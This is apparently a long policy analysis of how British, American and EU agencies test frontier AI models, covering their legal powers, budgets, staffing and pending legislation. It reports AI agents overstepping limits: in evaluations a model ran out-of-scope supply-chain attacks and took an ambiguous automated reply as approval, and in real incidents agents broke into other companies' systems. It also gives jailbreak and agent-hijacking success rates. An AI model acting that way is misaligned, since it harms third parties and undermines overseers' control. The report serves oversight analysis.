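In April the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* notes that the network was small and weakly defended. Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of the success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Still, at a 30% success rate, an attacker making ten independent attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

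The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced Mythos. Ministers used them at once in their *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*, warning that Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model the institute had assessed before. They also cited the institute's estimate that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, up from every eight months previously. At the new rate, capabilities would grow eightfold in a year, compared with less than threefold at the old rate.

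The September results came from a simulation the institute ran before GPT-6 Astra's release, with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off. The institute gave the model a security task and tested whether it would attack targets outside the task's scope. The model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people then install) in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

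"Despite being told not to" is a little strong for the 29.2%. The institute later tightened the instructions, confining the task to a list of local systems, and the model then completed such attacks only occasionally. It also often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. This suggests the model was seeking approval, although the experimenters' reply was also ambiguous.

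The main limitation, as the institute acknowledged, is that the model may have noticed that it was in a simulation. It is unclear how this would affect the result, since a model that thinks nothing is real might attack more freely, or it might behave better because it suspects a test. After reviewing the transcripts alongside earlier incidents, the institute concluded only that it was "possible" the model would try this in the real world. The institute said that information about past incidents helps it assess models, as the summer's break-ins did here, so companies' incident reports are useful to testers as well as to victims.

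On 1 December the institute published results from a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, which has stronger defences and no deliberately planted route in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many of the institute's caveats, including that the models' safeguards were off and that no security team was watching the network. A set-up error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the designers had intended, so the result provides little evidence about whether a model could get in from outside.

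The institute spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The set-up error may partly explain the wrong prediction, but a well-staffed government body with early access to models still misjudged what the next few models would do. More staff or disclosure might not have prevented this.

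These results do not bind developers, and the institute cannot stop a release. It exerts its influence through ministers. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read to a parliamentary committee from a letter the institute had sent him. In it, the institute said it believed, with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's warning that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham is seeking an international agreement on AI through the G20 and has set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

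### When the White House asked for first look

Events in September 2026 showed that relying on developers' goodwill was dangerous even when the developers had not withdrawn it. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic did not provide the institute with Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations. An executive order in June had already provided for the US government to preview certain models before any other "trusted partner", as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* noted.

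Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that its "trusted relationships" still let it test a range of important models, and that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. This was true, so the interruption was only partial. On 12 October Narayan announced that, thanks to talks with Washington, the institute would again get the most powerful models before release (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, apparently counting from the first press report of the request to the first report of its reversal. The institute had already gone without Mythos 5.1 before that first press report. Asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be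 "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Critics want the government to legislate. Labour's manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful models, and in July 2025 a minister repeated that legislation was coming. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that December that the government had yet to introduce a bill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November 2026 that the institute still had no power to compel anyone. When an MP argued that voluntary commitments were insufficient, a minister replied that existing rules already cover AI at the point of use and that the government had taken new powers over chatbots, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Those rules may be worthwhile, but they don't give testers access to a model before its release.

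The better defence of the voluntary system is that it has given the institute unusually deep access. Testing shows companies flaws they can fix, so they have a reason to hand over helpful-only versions of their models and monitoring data that a statute might not have listed. Under a legal duty, companies might provide only the minimum required, with lawyers deciding what counts as compliance. But Parliament could set a minimum and leave companies free to offer more, and the institute had no remedy under the voluntary system when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without early testing.

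A law that made testing a condition of offering a model in Britain would have covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. It would probably not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic wasn't offering that model in Britain and the American government was asking the company to hold back. Britain has to negotiate over that kind of refusal because it can't legislate for it.

The institute could continue some of its work if it lost early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point to Inspect, its free testing software, which several other national institutes use, and suggest that the institute do more to build up Britain's private testing firms. The institute can also test open-weight models without asking permission, because anyone can download and run them. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven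 months earlier. If capabilities double every four months, a government that could test only open models would be between one and two doublings behind.

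## The US testing centre CAISI: expertise without authority

Unlike the UK institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is in the same country as most of the leading developers. But it has much less money and apparently less influence over its own government, and it has no legal power over developers either.

The Biden administration created the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to MeriTalk. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency whose face-recognition tests Whittlestone and Clark admired. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it CAISI, dropping "safety" from its name. A year later Congress had not formally authorised the centre, FedScoop noted, so it exists at the discretion of the executive branch.

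In autumn 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name. Trump dislikes the term "AI", and RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) mentions an executive order telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead. NIST has also retitled its general page on AI *Super intelligence*.

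### How the centre tests models

Developers give the centre access to their models under voluntary agreements. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two, which covered major new models before and after release. The centre's researchers test a model and give the company feedback. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which argues for a stronger centre, points out that nobody at the companies or in the federal government has a legal duty to act on the findings. A developer can decline to sign, and one that has signed can release its model whatever the results. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the description of the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation.

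Like the UK institute, the centre can test open-weight models without an agreement. In September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. In one test, the researchers made overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safety training. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In another test, agents encountered malicious instructions while working on a user's task. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on the American models.

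American developers have had time to train their models against common jailbreaks, so the 8% may be a poor guide to how well those models would resist a new one. The gap would still matter to a company choosing between the models.

Less is publicly known about what the centre has found in American frontier models. Transformer reports that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute but none found by CAISI. CAISI may still have found some, since the companies choose what goes into those documents and some of the centre's results may be secret.

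Transformer also writes that the centre is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, then its head of AI safety, who previously led alignment work at OpenAI. Christiano has since left, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in summer 2026.

### A budget of $10 million, or $15 million

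Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre in fiscal 2026, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The centre received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government technology. Transformer puts the centre's total for 2026 at about $15 million, counting half the loan.

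Estimates of the gap between CAISI's budget and the UK institute's differ mainly over whether to count the American loan. Transformer puts British funding at almost six times CAISI's, whereas Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* implies a ratio of about eight. Six times $15 million (with the loan) is $90 million, and eight times $10 million (without it) is $80 million, so the two sources roughly agree on the British budget. Eight is the better ratio for comparing regular funding, and six for comparing what the two bodies could spend in 2026.

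Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative from California, has introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), which would write the centre into law. It would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032. Obernolte calls that "insufficient" and thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million, slightly more than the British institute has. He concedes that nobody can yet know the right figure.

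In June he offered a committee amendment for the higher amount and then withdrew it. According to Transformer, the figure is lower also because of a House rule that stops a bill from allocating more to an agency than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million. Even that amount would not be guaranteed, because an authorisation only permits spending and Congress has to appropriate the money separately.

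Few people in Washington seem to oppose more money for the centre in principle. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the $100 million. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Obernolte at a hearing in July that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", because the experts it needs can easily earn more in the private sector. He wants to recruit them for "tours of duty" in government.

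OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company might sincerely want a competent outside tester, but it also risks fairly little by supporting one that can't stop a release.

### Did the centre's findings matter in 2026?

In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's antipathy towards that company, and no test result seems to have played a part.

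Later that month the administration chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that at about the same time Lutnick invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre.

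On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order required agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner received it. The order explicitly rules out using the framework to require a licence or government clearance for a new model.

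CAISI has a role in this testing, so the order could bring it earlier access to models. It is unclear whether any of the centre's results influenced the order. Under the framework, no release depends on what the testers find. If they discovered on day 29 that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the developer might choose to wait, or a senior official might put pressure on it, but the framework would give nobody the power to stop the release.

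**Export controls on Anthropic's models.** The administration had other ways to restrict a model, however. That summer it blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable by imposing export controls on them. This is the most informative case of the year because CAISI probably had relevant evidence. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that Fall had been briefed on its technical capabilities.

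The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people with access to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. It also cites a Politico report naming seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos, and Fall was not among them. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

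These reports suggest that the centre's findings had little influence, but they can't rule out that the findings mattered more. A cabinet secretary can rely on a test result without inviting the person who produced it to the meeting, and press accounts of White House decisions tend to focus on rivalries. Transformer says CAISI also played only a minor part in the administration's decisions to delay and then approve GPT-5.6.

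**The halt to published reports.** In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Outsiders therefore can't compare what the testers found with what officials then did. The centre also lost its most direct way to influence anyone outside the government. British ministers used their institute's Mythos results to warn businesses about cyberattacks, but American businesses can no longer read CAISI's findings on new models.

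Governments have good reasons to withhold some details, such as instructions for reproducing an attack, but they can usually leave those out and still publish the attack's success rate. Members of Congress began asking about the halt in August. In November, the White House did not answer specific questions from the Associated Press about the centre.

Chris Fall, CAISI's second director, resigned on 20 July after three months in the post (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Quartz (2026). But *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official indicated everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim. There is no evidence that he resigned because of a dispute over test results.

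Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director 20 days earlier, took over as acting head of CAISI. Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but on 8 November, 16 weeks later, the Associated Press reported that the centre still didn't have one. OpenAI disclosed the day after Fall resigned that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and the centre had no permanent director for most of the period in which companies disclosed that year's break-ins.

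### The October plan to move officials to the White House

On 12 October The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told the site that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leadership needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI. In November two former government officials told Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, suggesting a looser arrangement than the one reported in October.

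Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, also objects to the shift towards treating model safety as a national-security matter, which favours secrecy and draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He says decisions that affect the public so much should be "explained and rationalized in the public eye". Others argue that working closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

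The critics are right about the danger, but the Commerce Department was not protecting the centre from it. The White House removed one director and the administration stopped the reports while the centre still answered to Lutnick. The export-control decision also supports the case for moving. The testers seem to have had results, but the people making the decision were in another building. If the centre's officials attend meetings on such decisions in future, their results are more likely to be considered.

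But the public still wouldn't know those results, so a White House that ignored or rewrote them would face little criticism. Resuming publication would address much of the critics' objection, and the officials could still work at the White House.

Influence that depends on particular patrons can also disappear quickly. In November Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as acting national cyber director because Cairncross was leaving, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director*. Cairncross was one of the two men the centre's officials were supposed to report to, and his departure came to light less than six weeks after the plan became public. Associated Press still put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year in November.

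### What H.R. 9363 would and would not change

H.R. 9363 would give the centre a basis in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. A commerce secretary could then no longer simply abolish it, and Transformer suggests that the added stability might attract talent. The version that Obernolte put to the House Science Committee, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would let the secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual civil-service rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns. Obernolte proposed lifting the cap of 15, but withdrew that amendment too. The secretary would also have to report to Congress every year on the centre's budget, its staffing gaps and any new AI capabilities that could affect national security.

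Testing agreements with developers would remain voluntary under the bill, which expressly gives the centre's director no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority.

A confidentiality clause would bar the centre from publishing information from a developer without the developer's consent. It would also bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from using that information to regulate the activity it concerns. Developers would probably share more on these terms. But if a company gave CAISI records showing that its internal model was dangerous, a state regulator could not act on those records.

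The clause also leaves unclear whether the centre can publish test results without the developer's consent. The director is allowed to publish evaluations, but most evaluations of unreleased models depend on access that the developer provides, so a company could argue that the results reveal information it supplied.

The table sets the events of 2026 against the provisions in that version of the bill.

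| Event in 2026 | Relevant provision | Likely difference |
|---|---|---|
| White House removes the director after four days | The commerce secretary appoints a qualified director, who has no protection from removal | None |
| Commerce Department takes down the page on testing agreements | No duty to publish agreements | None |
| Officials decide on export controls, apparently with little input from the testers | The director joins any White House process on AI policy that involves several agencies, and may send assessments directly to the National Security Council | Some, because the director would have a hearing but no veto |
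| Administration halts the reports | The director may publish evaluations | Small, because publication is optional and the director could lose the job over it |
| Centre goes without a permanent director | The secretary must appoint a director within three months of the law's passage | Some at first, but the bill sets no deadline for replacing a director who leaves |
| Officials report informally to the White House | The centre is part of NIST | Little, because the bill does not forbid informal reporting |

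The guaranteed place in White House discussions is probably the most useful of these provisions. It would give the centre the main benefit that supporters see in the October plan without moving its staff out of NIST. But the guarantee would end when the law expired, five years after it passed.

The bill would also allow the commerce secretary to study moving the centre out of NIST. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have discussed moving it to another department, because Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety. The Department of Energy, for example, has national-security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

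### Other bills would give the authority to someone else

Congress is considering legal powers over frontier models, but the main proposals don't give those powers to CAISI. In July Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the secretary would have to support a final order with a written finding and justify the order at a hearing if the developer requested one. The secretary would need staff who can test a model and defend the result against the developer's experts.

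*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill never mentions CAISI. It assigns most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but as introduced it authorised no money for that office and gave it no special hiring powers. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have given these responsibilities, including licensing private auditors, to CAISI, along with $100 million a year. The essay argues that the new office will probably be unprepared and underpowered. That seems a fair reading of the July text, though the essay acknowledges that the sponsors could still fill the gaps.

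Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced another bill on 10 November that would require testing before release. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to their models for 30 days, which the government could extend by another 30. They would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but if the government missed its deadline, they could release the model anyway. This would give the NSA's findings legal force, which CAISI's lack. Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act would instead have NIST lead the testing and verification of models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That might keep the work with CAISI's staff.

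H.R. 9363 has made little visible progress since the summer. Obernolte introduced it on 18 June with four co-sponsors, according to the U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), and the House Science Committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to 0. On 5 August the bill tracker Modern Action still listed that vote as the latest action.

On 24 November, Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that Obernolte said House Republicans hoped to pass their summer AI bill before the new Congress begins on 3 January. The bill it describes would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Those figures match the draft Great American AI Act rather than H.R. 9363, so it is unclear which text the House would vote on.

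Bills that have not become law by 3 January lapse, and their sponsors have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new majority will not necessarily hurt a bill to codify CAISI, since the committee's Democrats voted for the current one and Lofgren wanted to give the centre five times as much money.

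## The EU AI Office: legal powers and the staff to use them

The EU AI Office can order a developer to answer questions and fine it for refusing, powers that the British and American testing bodies lack. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, three weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It therefore had to use its new powers almost at once, with only a few dozen safety specialists.

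### What developers have to tell the Office

Article 52 of the Act requires developers to notify the Commission of models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced ones. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand chips that each sustained 10^15 operations a second would reach that threshold in about 12 days. The developer then has two weeks to notify, and it can't wait for the model's release. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that providers must notify when they know they are developing such a model. Officials should therefore learn of the model before its release, though they will learn little from a notification about what it can do.

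Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation on how it built and tested the model. Most large developers have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for complying with the Act. The Code's standard documentation form marks each item as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers (companies that build products on someone else's model). Officials receive their items only if they ask for them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and Meta as the most prominent company that has not signed. The Commission has said that companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

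Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk. According to Nemko Digital's summary, they must assess and reduce the risks, evaluate the model, protect it against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. But developers can report only what they have noticed, and OpenAI took weeks to notice that its agent had broken into Medicare.

Article 91 lets officials demand the documentation and any further information they need to check compliance. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. In the invented example, the Office could use Article 91 to obtain the 14 successes that the developer left out of its test report. But someone there would first have to think to ask whether the developer had tested other versions of the model.

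If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Office test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. It can demand access through an API (a connection that lets outside software use the model) or by other means, including source code. The law firm CMS noted that the draft rules for these evaluations also mentioned model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The final rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A decision requesting access must specify the technical means and the time limit, and the European Commission may also set minimum requirements for speed and throughput (how much work the connection can handle in a given time). Without such a requirement, a developer could grant access but allow so few queries an hour that 400 runs of a hacking test would take a year.

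Article 93 also lets the Commission order a developer to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph estimates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, is more than €9 billion.

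Under Article 101, a model provider that ignores a request or refuses access can be fined up to 3% or €15 million. Legal commentators differ on this maximum. Mondaq gives it correctly, but Christoph gives 1% or €7.5 million, which is the Article 99 maximum for AI systems.

Officials' investigative powers also differ between models and systems. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff. According to Mondaq, the powers to interview staff and inspect premises come from the rules on AI systems that the Office supervises, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model. For the model itself, the Office relies on documents, answers and tests.

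The Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and says it may turn to these formal powers where the dialogues are not enough.

### Which facts become public

Very little of this information reaches the public. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, leaving out trade secrets, and requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training. It also creates a public database of high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software, but this does not include general-purpose models.

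| Information | Who receives it | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| That a model with systemic risk exists | Commission | Yes, through the list |
| Summary of training content | Everyone | Yes |
| Technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities on request; downstream providers get a part | No |
| Reports of serious incidents | AI Office | No |
| Answers to requests for information | AI Office | No |
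| Tips from whistleblowers and complaints from downstream providers | AI Office | No |

The last row describes channels that the Office has launched to support enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). They could help considerably with the disclosure gap. An engineer who used the internal version of a model every day would know about a result that the company had left out of its report, and could tell the Office even if the Office had not known to ask.

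Secrecy makes developers more willing to share information, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the Office is getting useful test results or just a lot of paperwork. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, declined to give details of the information that the Act had forced companies to provide, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express.

### How many people does the Office have?

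Published counts range from 36 to more than 140, mainly because they cover different groups.

| Date | Count | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125, with 35 more planned | Whole Office |
| May 2026 | More than 125 | Whole Office |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | Whole Office |
| June 2026 | More than 40 | AI safety unit |
| 28 July 2026 | 36 | Enforcement team |
| 31 July 2026 | 38 more | New staff to monitor companies |
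| Autumn 2026 | About 125 | Whole Office |

The best figures are the June ones, which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, gave in a formal reply to a member of the European Parliament. Pisonero Hernández said in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The total of 125 is probably out of date. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gave it in autumn 2025, the European Commission's *European AI Office* page still gave it the following May, and AFP repeated it after the summer.

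Stan's count of 36 is close to the safety unit's 40 and probably covers mostly the same people. The rest of the Office includes units for robotics, health and innovation policy, so its total headcount is a poor measure of its capacity to supervise frontier models. Fortune reports that the 38 newcomers would begin monitoring AI companies, but does not say which unit they would join or when. If all of them joined the safety unit, it would have about 80 people.

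Pour Demain, a think tank, wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph reports that the think tank thinks the Commission's projected staff and budget look inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. Amendments to the AI Act that the EU agreed in 2026 add to that work by making the Office the sole supervisor of AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and of those built into very large online platforms.

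Virkkunen has said that about ten companies have the most advanced models. A safety unit of 40 could assign four people to each company to read its documentation, follow up incidents, question it and perhaps test its models. A unit of 160 could assign 16. This estimate is crude, since not everyone in a unit supervises companies and the compliance unit also does some of the work, but four people are clearly too few to run serious evaluations of a new model every few months. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, asked for at least 200 people across the safety and compliance units.

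### Why the Office hires slowly

Transformer found AI Office job advertisements with salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, or about £41,000 to £89,000. Britain's AI Security Institute pays technical staff £65,000 to £145,000, though the gap is narrower after tax because EU staff pay little tax on their salaries. Neither can match salaries at the leading AI companies, but the EU's rigid pay scales leave little room for an allowance like the British institute's.

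The Office also has far fewer people to choose from, because its staff must be EU citizens. It faces informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities too, though a consultant on EU staffing told Transformer he didn't think any hard rule required it. Siddhi Pal, of the think tank Interface, said Europe has few AI experts, and many move to the United States or prefer other European cities to Brussels.

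Hiring takes several months, and some candidates take other jobs while they wait. In autumn 2025 the Office still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. The Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as adviser in August 2026, about 20 months after applications closed in December 2024.

The Office has nevertheless recruited some strong people, including Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. At least two of its staff moved in the opposite direction in 2025. The Office also hires contractors, who don't have to fit the EU's pay scales. A European Commission call for tenders on AI safety included a contract for evaluating agents.

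### The Scientific Panel

The Commission can also get around its hiring rules through a Scientific Panel of 60 outside experts. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced their appointment on 1 June, for renewable two-year terms. Candidates needed a PhD or equivalent experience and had to be independent of any AI provider. At least 80% of the experts had to come from the EU or the European Free Trade Association, which includes Norway and Switzerland, according to the European Commission. The membership list shows ten people with other nationalities, whom the Office could not have hired as permanent officials. They include Yoshua Bengio of Canada, the lead author of the *International AI Safety Report*.

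As well as advising, the Panel can issue an alert about a model by a simple majority. An alert lets the Commission request information, evaluate the model or order measures, and may lead to the model being classified as having systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a third of the members can authorise steps to obtain information from a developer, so 20 experts could raise a question that the Office had overlooked.

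The European Commission notes that the Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which companies had lost control of their models. The Panel's advice helps with the expertise gap, but most members have university jobs and can't replace full-time staff who know a company's models well and read its answers every day.

### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is well placed to know because his firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because a Commission spokesman had already said on 26 August that more than 30 companies had been contacted (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Mondaq's date may come from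 a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* describes.

The companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia. About ten with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 received questions about copyright, Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission at first refused to name any of them. On 9 October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were on the list, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

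According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the Office's safety questions covered security, including whether developers ran their models in environments the models couldn't break out of. The other safety questions covered how developers used independent experts to test models and how they monitored models after release. Virkkunen said the Office had enclosed guidance on how an external evaluation should work. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not taken part in the informal dialogues.

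The letters were titled "Simple request for information", and Regnier used the same phrase when he explained why the Commission would not name the recipients, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. Under the rules on AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request about a system, but it can be fined if it gives a false or misleading answer, according to Mondaq. The Office has to issue a formal decision to force a reply.

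Article 91 makes no such distinction for models and requires the provider to supply the information. The August letters concerned the duties of model providers, so Article 91 most likely governs the letters. If so, a company that ignored one would risk a fine of up to 3% of its turnover. Mondaq and dpa call the requests binding. "Simple" probably meant only that the Commission was not yet accusing anyone.

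All the companies replied, and on 9 November the Office was still analysing their answers, Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. On 6 November, 74 days after the first letters, the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about that year's break-ins. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which of them had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates these questions to October, but Virkkunen's own date is more reliable. The two companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

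Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had privately told them about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But by November Virkkunen still had no overall picture, even though the companies had been filing incident reports. She said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported.

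Her second explanation is more troubling for the Office, because a company can't hand over what it hasn't yet found, even under a legal demand. At best, the demand can prompt the company to look. The question about the number of incidents is useful because a developer can't answer it honestly without searching its records.

In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies. Opening proceedings then would not be slow by the Commission's standards. Christoph points out that the EU's rules for very large online platforms took effect in August 2023 and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

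### Does the Act cover models still in testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic were testing models when their agents broke into other companies' systems, and the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers whom Constantin cites say this exclusion puts the incidents outside the Office's authority. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, also say that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". Benifei's view carries some weight because he was a lead negotiator of the Act. But the four are campaigning for separate rules on AI companies' liability for harm, which the EU shelved, so they have a reason to emphasise the gap.

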